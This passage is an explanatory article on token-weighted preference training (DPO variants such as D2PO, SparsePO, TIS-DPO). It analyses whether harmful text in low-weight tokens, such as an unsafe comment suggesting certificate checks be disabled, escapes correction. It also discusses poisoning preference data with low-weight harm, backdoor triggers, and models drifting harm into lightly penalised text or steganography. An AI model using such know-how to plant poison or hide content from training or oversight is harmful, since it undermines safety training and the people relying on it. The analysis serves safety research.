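# Token-weighted preference training and harmful content in low-weight tokens

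## Preference training and token weights

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model to make it more likely to write answers like the better one and less likely to write answers like the worse one. The standard method treats each answer as a whole. Many recent methods instead give each token, a small piece of text, its own weight, so tokens that seem unimportant barely affect the adjustment. This raises the safety question of whether harmful content in low-weight tokens can go uncorrected.

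Suppose a user asks for a short Python script that copies a folder to a remote server. The two answers contain nearly identical, working code, but one has a comment near the end advising the reader to switch off certificate checking if the upload fails, which would let someone else on the network pose as the server. An annotator correctly marks that answer as worse, solely because of the comment. If the training software treats code comments as filler and gives them almost no weight, the update will mostly affect the code and barely affect the unsafe advice, so the model may well keep giving it.

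### The loss, token by token

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which can be words, fragments of words, punctuation marks, or line breaks. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm of that product is a sum with one term per token, which makes it possible to weight tokens separately.

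A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, the chosen response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$. The older way of learning from such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to score answers and then trains the language model to score well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, keeps a common assumption about annotators: the probability that a person prefers one answer to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between the two answers' rewards, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. They then showed that, for a model trained to earn reward without straying far from its starting point, the reward of an answer equals $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone.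 Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from just before preference training. Both answers share the prompt, so the extra term cancels, and the loss for one pair comes out as

$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[A(y^+) - A(y^-)\right]$$

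$A(y)$ is $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the response $y$, which is positive if training has made that response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The margin $m$ is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference during training. The loss shrinks as the margin grows, regardless of which tokens in the two responses produce the growth.

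Now write $a_t$ for the log-ratio of a single token, meaning the log of the probability that the model in training gives it minus the log of the probability that the reference model gives it. The margin becomes

$$m = \beta\left[\sum_t a_t^+ - \sum_t a_t^-\right]$$

Every token enters this sum with a coefficient of 1, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*. Token weighting replaces the ones with numbers of the designer's choosing:

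$$m_w = \beta\left[\sum_t w_t^+ a_t^+ - \sum_t w_t^- a_t^-\right]$$

When every $w_t$ is 1, the method is plain DPO. The weight estimator is the rule or model that computes the weights, and the weight floor is the smallest weight it can give. A weighting in which some weights are exactly zero is called a mask. Some schemes weight both answers, while others weight only the rejected one. Some also rescale the weights to average 1, so lowering the weight on one token raises it on others.

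Suppose the harmful comment in the Python example is 15 tokens long, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has changed nothing yet, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model then halves the probability of each token in the comment and changes nothing else, the margin under plain DPO rises to 1.04 and the loss falls to 0.30. If those 15 tokens have a weight of 0.05, the same change lowers the loss only to 0.67, and if they are masked, the loss stays at 0.69. The penalty, meaning the downward push that training gives to a token in a rejected response, therefore shrinks with the token's weight, though even a masked token's probability can change indirectly because all tokens share the model's parameters. Low weights also loosen the tie to the reference model, since $a_t$ measures distance from it. Huang and colleagues note that their scheme leaves the model more room to depart from the reference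 on unimportant tokens.

Low weights are not inherently bad for safety. If an annotator overlooks a harmful comment in a chosen response, a low weight on the comment's tokens means that training promotes it less. Low weights are a concern when the harmful comment is in the rejected response, whether or not the annotator noticed it, because training then discourages the comment less.

### Why researchers weight tokens

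A preference label covers a whole answer, but most of a rejected answer is usually fine. *GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that lists flights of 8, 4 and 6 hours with a two-hour delay at each border, and asks for the total travel time as JSON, a standard data format. The rejected answer adds up the flights correctly and produces well-formed JSON, but it leaves out the delays, writes the total as text rather than a number, and adds a field nobody requested. Plain DPO penalizes every token in this answer, including the brackets and quotation marks that the model will need for future JSON answers.

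Careful weighting does seem to reduce this problem. Dutulescu and colleagues trained with $\beta$ at 0.002, a setting so aggressive that plain DPO loses almost all of its performance. Their weights, which spare rejected tokens whose penalty would work against the chosen response, averaged 47.8% over 11 benchmarks. Giving every rejected token the mean of those weights averaged 45.7%, and random weights averaged 44.5%. The gaps were much wider on HumanEval+, a coding benchmark, where the scores were 75.4%, 62.4% and 53.9% respectively. So a gentler penalty overall explains part of the gain, and the choice of which tokens to spare explains a good deal of the rest. The benchmarks cover mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, but not safety.

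Another argument is based on token frequency. In *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*, Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that 69 distinct tokens made up 55.1% of all response text in a widely used preference dataset. These tokens, such as commas, "the" and line breaks, appear in both responses of a pair. A reward model that saw only the frequent tokens of each response agreed with the human labels 51.7% of the time, close to chance, compared with 67.8% for complete responses. Saini and colleagues therefore mask these tokens, and their models improve on general chat benchmarks.

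On average, then, these tokens carry little information about which answer people prefer, but one of them can still matter in a particular answer. The masked list for one of the tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) includes the digits 0 to 5, and a safe dose of a drug can differ from a dangerous one by a single digit.

### Two meanings of "importance weighting"

The phrase comes from statistics, where it has nothing to do with whether something matters. Suppose pensioners make up a fifth of a town but two fifths of the people who answered a poll. The pollster counts each pensioner's answer at half weight (0.2 divided by 0.4) and everyone else's at 1.33 (0.8 divided by 0.6), and the average is right for the town again. This is importance sampling. In general, to learn the average of some quantity $f$ under a distribution $p$ from samples of another distribution $q$, one weights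 each sample by the ratio of its probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[f(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The pensioners have a low weight because the sample contains too many of them, not because their answers matter less. The weighting makes their total influence match their share of the population.

In much of the work on token weighting, a low weight expresses a judgement that the token matters little, and the data contains no surplus of similar tokens to compensate. Saini and colleagues openly state that they apply no importance-sampling correction and that their mask deliberately changes the training objective. If such a judgement is wrong about the comment in the Python script, the training loss undercounts the comment.

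*TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) combines the two meanings. Liu and colleagues imagine an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward, treat the real data as a sample from the wrong distribution, and derive a weight for each token that depends exponentially on its reward. The correction would be unbiased if the true rewards were known, but they aren't, so Liu and colleagues estimate them from the gap between two models with opposite preferences and clip the estimates to keep training stable. The statistical correction therefore depends on a judgement about which tokens are good and which are bad. It aims to match the imagined dataset, which isn't the same as removing harm.

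Rafailov and colleagues also use the term "importance weight" for a factor in DPO that grows when the model ranks the two answers of a pair wrongly. That usage is not relevant here because the factor scales the whole pair, code and comments alike.

### Accident, planted data and adaptation

Harm can end up in low-weight text for quite different reasons, and the evidence differs for each.

Harmful content can escape the penalty by accident, as it did in the Python example. The estimator gave high weights to tokens that matter to the quality of an answer, but the harm was in other tokens, so the penalty missed it. How often this happens depends on how the estimator works and where harmful text tends to occur in ordinary answers.

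An attacker can also plant harmful data deliberately. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines training data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. *One Goal, Many Challenges (2025)* gives the example of a model that writes harmful answers when the prompt contains an odd tag and otherwise follows its safety training. An attacker who knows a weighting formula could try to write rejected answers whose harmful part gets a low weight. Low weights would hinder an attacker who wants to teach a model new harm through chosen responses, because the harmful part of those responses needs a high weight.

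The remaining case is a model that adapts to the penalty. In offline training the answers are fixed in advance, so the harmful comment in the dataset stays where it is. In online training the model writes new answers as it learns. If harmful content is penalized heavily in the body of an answer and lightly in the comments, training could gradually shift it into the comments without any intention on the model's part. An extreme form of this is steganography, which hides a message in text that looks ordinary, for instance in a pattern of choices between synonyms. The words carrying such a message would each look unimportant on their own.

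### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to test the question directly. A direct test would put known harmful text in tokens that a scheme gives low weights, train a model on the resulting preference pairs, and check whether it produces the harmful text more often than a model trained with plain DPO.

The closest work is *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which weights tokens to protect training from bad labels. Its experiments corrupt the data by reversing pairs, so that the better answer is labelled as the worse one, rather than by putting harm in a particular part of an answer. One of its examples shows why the difference matters. A rejected answer names Sydney as the capital of Australia, "as it is the largest city", and Zhu and colleagues class the quoted words as fluent text that isn't directly responsible for the error. Those words may not cause the error directly,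 but they are the bad reasoning that makes it sound plausible, and a scheme that gives them little weight does little to correct that reasoning.

*TPO (2026)* also tests poisoning by swapping the labels of whole pairs, between 10% and 40% of them. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks (2026)* is more relevant to harmful content. A tenth of the preference pairs in each run were poisoned, and after training the attack succeeded on 30% of new prompts for a Pythia model and 7% for a Qwen model. But the models were trained with DPO rather than a token-weighted variant, so the result doesn't show how the poison's position in an answer affects the attack.

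*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning (2026)* masks tokens for safety during supervised fine-tuning. In that setting the model learns to imitate the tokens it trains on, so masking a harmful token keeps the model from learning to produce it. In preference training, masking a harmful token in a rejected response would instead remove the training signal that teaches the model to avoid it.

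## What a low weight does during training

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would change the loss, then adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Token weights affect the model only through that calculation, so the gradient of the weighted loss shows how large a correction a low-weight token receives.

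### The gradient of the weighted loss

The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m_w)$, and its derivative with respect to the margin $m_w$ is $-\sigma(-m_w)$. When the log-ratio $a_t^-$ of a rejected token rises by a small amount, the margin falls by $\beta w_t^-$ times that amount. The reference model is frozen, so a change in $a_t^-$ is simply a change in $\log p_t^-$, where $p_t^-$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token after the text before it. Multiplying the two derivatives gives

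$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial \log p_t^-} = \beta\,\sigma(-m_w)\,w_t^-$$

This product, the penalty, is positive, so raising the token's probability would raise the loss, and gradient descent makes the token less probable. For a chosen token, the same product appears with a minus sign and the weight $w_t^+$, so training makes the token more probable.

All the tokens in a pair share the factor $\sigma(-m_w)$, which *InfoPO* (2025) also derives for plain DPO. It is 0.5 when training starts, because the margin is 0, and it approaches 0 as the margin grows. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalties come out as follows:

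| Token weight | Penalty at margin 0 | Penalty at margin 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.0018 |
| 0.22 | 0.011 | 0.0004 |
| 0 (masked) | 0 | 0 |

A weight of 0.22 removes 78% of a token's penalty at any margin. The penalty also falls between margin 0 and margin 4 for every token, whatever its weight, because changes to easier tokens have already lowered the loss. Suppose the rejected Python script differs from the chosen one in a clumsy function name as well as its unsafe comment, and the model quickly learns to avoid the name. The margin rises, and the penalty on every token shrinks, including those in the comment, even if the comment is as probable as before. This problem also occurs in plain DPO, but a low weight makes it worse because the comment then adds little to the margin, and the loss can get close to zero without its contribution.

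A margin of 4 requires only a small change per token. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and every weight at 1, the log-ratios of the two answers have to move apart by 40. Spread evenly over two answers of 200 tokens each, that is 0.1 per token, so each rejected token loses only about a tenth of its probability. Real changes are far less even, but reaching this margin doesn't guarantee that any particular passage has become rare.

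Suppose, as a simplification, that each token's log-probability moved only in response to its own penalty. Over training, it would then fall in total by an amount proportional to the token's weight, because all the tokens in the pair share the other two factors at every step. By the time a full-weight token had dropped to 1% of its original probability, a token with a weight of 0.22 would have dropped to 36%, and a masked token would still be at 100%.

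The effect of a token's weight depends on how it compares with the other tokens' weights. If every token in both answers had a weight of 0.22, the result would be plain DPO with $\beta$ at 0.022 instead of 0.1. The absolute size of the gradient also matters less than it might appear from the table, because common optimizers such as AdamW rescale each update according to the size of recent gradients.

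The derivation treats the weights as constants. This is correct for TIS-DPO, where Liu and colleagues compute the weights before preference training begins, but incomplete for methods that learn the weights at the same time as the model.

### Masks and weight floors

A token at a weight floor above zero still gets some penalty, and repetition can make up for part of the reduction. If a harmful phrase appears in 1,000 rejected responses with a weight of 0.22, it receives the same total penalty as it would from 220 appearances at full weight, provided the margins are similar. A masked phrase has a weight of zero, so it receives no penalty however often it appears, and raising $\beta$ doesn't change this because $\beta$ is multiplied by that zero.

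The weights in TIS-DPO have a minimum above zero, because they are exponentials of clipped reward estimates. Other methods give most tokens a weight of zero. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains on only the 30% of tokens that a scoring model rates most informative. The other 70% receive no direct correction, so harmful tokens are corrected directly only if the scoring model selects them.

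With a floor, harmful text in chosen responses also keeps a little influence, which may be enough for the model to learn from it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, knew some basic French, apparently from stray French phrases in those documents. Unlike low-weight tokens, those phrases had full weight, but they were a tiny share of the text.

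### Four placements of harmful text

Harmful text can be in the chosen or the rejected response, and its weight can be high or low. At margin 0 and with $\beta$ at 0.1, each harmful token gets one of four pushes:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | Up by 0.05: training teaches the harm | Up by 0.011: training teaches it weakly |
| Rejected response | Down by 0.05: training discourages the harm | Down by 0.011: training discourages it weakly |

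The upward and downward pushes are symmetrical, so whether low weights do more damage than good depends on which response usually contains the harmful content, and that depends on the annotators.

Suppose one answer in every pair contains the unsafe comment. Annotators notice it in a fraction $q$ of the pairs and mark that answer as worse. In the other pairs they judge on other grounds, and the comment is equally likely to be in the chosen or the rejected response. Overall, the comment is in the rejected response in $(1+q)/2$ of the pairs and in the chosen response in $(1-q)/2$. If its weight $w$ is the same in both, the upward and downward pushes partly cancel, leaving an average downward push of $0.05\,w\,q$ at margin 0. If annotators notice the comment 60% of the time, that is 0.03 at full weight and 0.0066 at a weight of 0.22. If they never notice it, the average is zero at any weight,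 so a low weight does no harm. Low weights do the most damage when annotators are careful. They help when annotators prefer the harmful answer, perhaps because the bad advice sounds useful.

Sometimes the same harmful passage appears in both answers. If everything before it is also identical, plain DPO pushes its probability up and down by equal amounts, so the pushes cancel. With token weighting they may not cancel, because the net upward push on each token is proportional to $w_t^+ - w_t^-$. In a scheme that lowers weights only in rejected responses, a shared harmful token with weight 1 in the chosen response and 0.22 in the rejected one gets a net upward push of 0.039 at margin 0. Training would then make the passage more likely, although the preference label gives no reason to do so.

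The symmetry also has limits in practice. A high weight in a chosen response doesn't guarantee that the text becomes more probable, because DPO rewards a wider gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and the gap can widen while both responses become less probable. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) attributes part of this to the logarithm. Raising a token's probability from 0.5 to 1 adds only 0.69 to its log-probability, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.005 subtracts 4.6, so it can be easier to widen the gap by lowering the rejected response's probability. *Rethinking DPO* adds that when both responses lose probability, it shifts to unlabelled answers outside the training pairs.

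The decline can continue over several passes through the data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports experiments in which 99.63% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified loss that pulls such responses back towards the reference model, the figure was 4.21%. The model may therefore learn harmful text in a chosen response less reliably than the table suggests, although a response can lose probability overall while some of its tokens gain it.

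### Low-weight text as context

A token's weight applies to the prediction of that token, but the token stays in the model's input when it predicts later tokens. When the model predicts the next line of the Python script, its input includes the unsafe comment even if the comment has zero weight. The gradient for that later line also passes through the model's internal representation of the comment, so low-weight text still affects what the model learns.

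*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (Wang, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pretraining method based on this distinction. The method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), lets a model read risky text while either masking the loss on the risky tokens or penalizing the model for predicting them. Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, near the end of its pretraining and trained it on about 4 billion more tokens, including 212 million from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter.

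The model trained normally on all of this text produced significantly more toxic continuations than any other version. Adding toxic documents raised toxicity much less when Wang and colleagues masked the sentences that a classifier had marked as toxic or possibly toxic. The model trained with masking still learned something from those sentences. Simple classifiers distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones better when they used its internal states than when they used those of the normally trained model.

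Rathi and Radford compared masking tokens with removing them completely. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. The models were meant to know little medicine, which stood in for dangerous knowledge, but to be otherwise normal. A classifier marked the medical tokens in the training text. In one version, the model could read those tokens but got no loss on them. In the other, a placeholder replaced each medical token, so the model couldn't read it either.

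After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. With whole documents filtered out instead, the fraction was about a 30th. Rathi and Radford then trained the models on medical text to see how quickly the missing ability came back. The largest models needed about three times as many tokens to recover after masking as after a standard method for erasing knowledge from a finished model, and about thirteen times as many after removal. Removal was therefore roughly four times as durable as masking, which fits their suggestion that a model can build useful representations of tokens it reads but never has to predict.

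Masking was about a tenth as effective when Rathi and Radford started it only after 40% of the training. Preference training comes after pretraining, so masking harmful text at that stage can prevent further training on that text but can't remove what the model learned in pretraining.

Both experiments use imitation training, so their results apply most directly to harmful text in a chosen response. Masking that text avoids training the model to produce it, but the model can still learn from it as context.

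In a rejected response, a masked comment still affects training as context for later tokens. Suppose the line after the unsafe comment follows its advice and switches off certificate checking. If the comment is masked and the line has full weight, training makes the line less probable after that comment but doesn't directly make the comment less probable. The model could end up giving the bad advice and then writing safe code. If the comment comes last in the answer, no later token depends on it, so it has no effect as context.

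### Changes through shared parameters

The gradients also show how shared parameters carry a change from one token to another. Let $s$ be any token, and let $g_s$ be the gradient of its log-probability with respect to all the model's parameters. After one small step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$, its log-probability changes by approximately

$$\Delta\log p_s \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-m_w)\left[\sum_t w_t^+\,(g_s\cdot g_t^+) - \sum_t w_t^-\,(g_s\cdot g_t^-)\right]$$

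The dot product $g_s\cdot g_t$ is positive if the parameter changes that make token $t$ more probable also make $s$ more probable. Masking a token $s$ in the rejected response removes only the term that pairs $s$ with itself. That term always lowers the probability of $s$ and is often the largest, but the other terms remain. A masked harmful token will tend to become less probable if it has positive dot products with heavily penalized tokens, and more probable if it has positive dot products with heavily promoted ones.

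*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this kind of spillover. It tracks a chosen response and a copy edited with synonyms and different punctuation to keep the same meaning. It describes a "semantic spillover" between related responses, while a training step has a negligible effect on unrelated ones. If that holds for harmful text, penalizing unsafe advice in the main explanation of an answer could also make the same advice rarer in a masked comment.

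Research on how DPO reduces toxicity gives another reason for optimism. An earlier explanation was that DPO turns down a small set of "toxic neurons", the units inside the network most closely tied to toxic output. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2025) found that these neurons account for only 2.5% to 24% of the effect in four models, with the rest spread over the other neurons in the same type of layer. A change that broad could well affect toxic words that had no weight in training, although Yang and colleagues studied ordinary DPO and didn't test this.

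Spillover can also make a harmful token more likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) analyses training on a single preference pair in which each answer is one token. A language model scores each possible next token by comparing the token's vector, called its unembedding, with the model's internal state. The tokens that gain most from training are those whose unembeddings point in the same direction as the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. These tokens can be unrelated or even opposite in meaning to the chosen token. A masked harmful token could be among them, and masking would have removed the penalty that could counteract its gain.

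Tokens also compete directly, because the probabilities at each position add up to 1. A second experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how strong this competition can be. They trained OLMo 1B on short answers about fictional authors and tried to teach it the facts without teaching it to write the authors' names. They then asked it questions about the authors:

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
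|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| All tokens at full weight | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model often copied names from the questions. After training with the names masked, it mostly wrote "he" or "she" or left out the subject, although the loss did not penalize the names. The names became less probable because training had made other wordings more probable.

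A masked comment in a rejected response could become less probable in a similar way. If the chosen script has the next line of code where the rejected script has the comment, training makes that line more probable there and the comment less probable. This depends on the chosen response containing an alternative in a similar context. Where the two responses have already diverged, training on the chosen one may do little to make the comment less probable.

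The table also roughly shows how much an explicit penalty adds to a mask. Names appeared in 1.5% of answers with the penalty, compared with 4.1% with only the mask. In the toxicity experiment, however, the penalized model became slightly worse than the masked one at predicting harmless Reddit text. Avoiding that kind of damage is one reason to lower weights.

### Weights on the tie to the reference model

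In plain DPO, the log-ratios in the margin also serve as the tie to the reference model. Some methods add a separate term for this purpose and weight that as well. Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position it compares all the next-token probabilities of the model in training with those of the reference model, where the log-ratio looks only at the token that actually appears. Their loss is

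$$\text{loss} = -\log\sigma(m_w - \delta), \qquad \delta = \beta\left[\sum_t d_t^+ D_t^+ - \sum_t d_t^- D_t^-\right]$$

Here $D_t$ is the KL divergence at position $t$ and $d_t$ is its weight, which can be the same as the token weight $w_t$ or separate from it.

Because of the minus sign inside $\delta$, the loss rises when the model departs from the reference on a chosen response and falls when it departs on a rejected one. The term therefore keeps the model close to the reference on chosen responses and pushes it away on rejected ones. If both weights are zero for a harmful comment in a rejected response, neither the ordinary penalty nor this extra push applies to it. If only the ordinary penalty is masked, the extra push remains, but it rewards any departure from the reference at that position, including one that makes the comment more likely.

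The weights come from a small network that reads the reference model's internal states and trains together with the language model. Its last step turns every negative number into zero, so many tokens get a weight of exactly zero. But Christopoulou and colleagues derive their loss by dividing by the weight, and they assume that every weight is above some small positive number. In their formula for the ideal model, $\beta$ times the weight sets how strongly each token is tied to the reference model, so the tie disappears as the weight approaches zero.

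When the weights are learned, gradient descent can lower the loss by shrinking a harmful token's weight as well as by making the token less probable. If $w_t$ and $d_t$ are separate, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight of a rejected token is $\beta\,\sigma(\delta - m_w)\,a_t^-$. When the token has become more probable than it was under the reference model, $a_t^-$ is positive, so shrinking the weight lowers the loss. The weight network is shared across the whole dataset, so it can't easily assign a low weight to just one comment, but it could learn to assign low weights to a recognizable type of text.

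The share of text that a trained mask ignores depends on the task. When Christopoulou and colleagues trained a model to write positive film reviews, about 80% of the token weights were zero at the start, and in some runs that share fell to as little as 20% by the end. For helpful and harmless dialogue, they found that masks with 60% to 80% zeros worked best, possibly because a single toxic term is enough for people to reject a response. That explanation fits insults and slurs, but it fits the unsafe Python comment poorly because every word in the comment is ordinary and the harm lies in what it recommends.

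Christopoulou and colleagues give toxic language as a motivation for their method, SparsePO, but report no toxicity measurements. They trained Pythia 1.4B, a small open model, on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue and tested it on reasoning and instruction-following. SparsePO averaged 6.65 with shared weights and 6.25 with separate ones, compared with 5.74 for DPO and 7.22 for the model before preference training. In the conference version, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2025) report that win rates, which measure how often a judge prefers the answers overall, rose by 10 percentage points in summarization and 3 in dialogue.

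These benchmarks are also a weak test of whether the weights fall on the right tokens. In a smaller experiment with general preference data, training with learned weights gave an average score of 8.14, compared with 7.51 for random weights. Restricting the learned weights to 0 and 1, which makes them a learned mask over tokens to ignore, gave 7.01, lower than random weights.

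## Weights that fall with position, and trailing text

The simplest weight estimator uses only a token's position in the answer, so it needs no second model and no judgement about content. If the weights fall from the start of the answer to the end, the text that comes last, such as a closing tip or a comment under the code, gets the lowest weights.

### Exponential decay in D2PO

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, introduced D2PO, a version of DPO in which a token's weight is a number $\gamma$, slightly below 1, raised to the power of the token's position $t$:

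$$m_w = \beta\left[\sum_t \gamma^t a_t^+ - \sum_t \gamma^t a_t^-\right]$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives plain DPO. Shao and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 0.99 and report that 0.98 worked best. At that value, the weight is 0.13 at token 100, 0.018 at token 200 and 0.00004 at token 500. Because the weights form a geometric series, the weight at any position in a long answer also equals the share of the total weight from that position onward. Half of the total falls on the first 34 tokens, a sentence or two, and under 2% falls after token 200. But training answers could be up to 2,048 tokens long, and the trained models' answers on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, averaged between 518 and 724 tokens.

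These weights never reach zero, but they become so small that the end of a long answer is effectively masked. A phrase at token 200 must appear about 57 times to receive the same penalty as one appearance at full weight, and a phrase at token 500 must appear about 24,000 times.

If the 15-token unsafe comment in the Python script starts at token 200, halving the probability of each of its tokens lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.30 under plain DPO, but only to 0.685 under D2PO.

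By default, D2PO counts positions from the start of the prompt rather than the start of the answer. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore multiplies every weight in both answers by 0.13. The proportions within an answer stay the same, so for that pair this has the same effect as a smaller $\beta$. Pairs with long prompts also count for less in training than pairs with short ones.

Shao and colleagues justify the decay with two measurements. They compared chat models before and after DPO and found that predictions changed most for early tokens. They also found that token probability rises with position in an answer, up to 0.9, which leaves less room for improvement in later tokens. Both measurements describe the average token, but a model can predict nearly all of an answer's ending with confidence and still write one dangerous line in it.

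Their theoretical analysis does put a price on neglecting the ending. It bounds how far the trained model can fall short of an ideal one when every token's reward counts in full. One term of the bound is

$$2R\left(H - \frac{1-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $H$ is the length of the answer and $R$ is the largest reward, positive or negative, that a single token can have. For a 500-token answer the term is zero at $\gamma = 1$ and about $900R$ at $\gamma = 0.98$. A second term, for the mismatch between the trained model and the ideal one, shrinks as $\gamma$ falls, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the best value lies somewhere between 0 and 1. Where exactly depends on how much reward is really at stake late in the answer, and a harmful ending is a case where a lot is.

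### What the D2PO benchmarks measure

In the main comparison, each model wrote five answers per prompt before training, and a reward model picked the best and worst as a preference pair. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the trained model's answers to a fixed baseline's. The first figure is the length-corrected result on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general requests, and the second is the result on Arena-Hard.

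| Model | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.01 | D2PO, $\beta$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 47.6% / 42.4% | 49.9% / 45.2% | 53.5% / 47.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.4% / 56.7% | 57.1% / 65.2% | 59.7% / 66.4% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 53.3% / 59.0% | 57.3% / 63.6% | 62.1% / 62.3% |

At the same $\beta$, D2PO beats DPO by 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 3.3 to 9.7 on Arena-Hard. Against DPO with the smaller $\beta$, the lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrinks to between 2.7 and 4.8 points, and on Arena-Hard the Mistral model does slightly worse with D2PO. So part of the advantage probably comes from a smaller effective $\beta$ rather than from favouring early tokens. Consistent with this, D2PO gained less when Shao and colleagues started counting positions at the answer, although it still beat DPO.

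They also tried values of $\gamma$ above 1, which favour late tokens, and got worse results. They read this as proof that early tokens are crucial, but the test is unfair because the weights grow so quickly. At $\gamma = 1.01$, a token at position 500 has a weight of about 145 and one at position 2,048 has a weight of about 700 million, so the final tokens of a long answer far outweigh the rest.

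A comparison of decay curves on Gemma 2 is more informative. The model trained with weights that fall as $1/t^\gamma$ scored 57.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 71.2% on Arena-Hard, against 59.7% and 66.4% with exponential decay, though its answers were somewhat longer. With an exponent near 1, this slower decay leaves more than a quarter of the total weight on tokens after the 200th in a 2,048-token answer, so the gains evidently don't require giving the end of an answer almost no weight. Training with full weight on the first part of the answer and none on the rest did worse than either curve, scoring 54.7% and 57.4%.

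Shao and colleagues also tested their models on mathematics, reasoning and truthfulness, and four people compared D2PO answers with DPO answers for accuracy, completeness and relevance. They did not test for harmful output, including harm placed late in an answer.

### Training on shortened answers

Another method is to cut off the end of each answer. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, kept only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of both answers in every preference pair. This amounts to masking the rest, because the remaining text all comes before the cut and so loses no context.

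They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on one preference dataset, Skywork, and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2. They also trained reward models on four datasets and tested them on RewardBench, where a reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. Language models wrote the answers in three of those datasets, and people wrote the answers in the fourth, SHP.

| Share of each answer kept | DPO win rate | Safety accuracy, Skywork | Safety accuracy, UltraFeedback | Safety accuracy, RLHFlow | Safety accuracy, SHP |
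|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 24.90% | 82.2% | 74.2% | 67.3% | 79.1% |
| 50% | 25.19% | 80.7% | 76.3% | 66.2% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 24.85% | 79.5% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 78.3% |
| 33% | 23.51% | 81.6% | 73.8% | 59.9% | 77.0% |
| 25% | 21.13% | 80.3% | 67.6% | 60.8% | 75.9% |

Training on half of each answer is enough for the full gain in win rate over the model's 21.45% before any training, but training on a quarter is not. Safety scores change by about two points or less when half of the text is removed. When only a quarter remains, they are 2 to 7 points lower than with complete answers.

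These safety scores are weak evidence about harm near the end of an answer, because the safety pairs in RewardBench mostly compare a refusal with an answer that complies, and that difference usually shows in the first sentence. Qi, Qiu and colleagues also warn that training on truncated data improves the metrics but may move a model further from what people value.

The study's findings also may not apply to a decay as steep as D2PO's. The study gives full weight to all 300 tokens in half of a 600-token answer, whereas D2PO gives token 300 a weight of 0.002.

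Low weights on late tokens do little damage if preference labels mostly reflect the first half of an answer, because a harmful ending is then almost as likely to be in the chosen response as in the rejected one. That may well be the usual situation in data labelled for general quality, but not in data from annotators who read to the end looking for harm.

### A prior that favours the middle

Position can enter a weighting scheme in other ways. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, mix a score based on content with a bell curve laid over the answer. In their method, TI-DPO, the weight of token $t$ in an answer of $T$ tokens is

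$$w_t = \lambda I_t + (1-\lambda)P_t, \qquad P_t = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu}{s}\right)^2\right)$$

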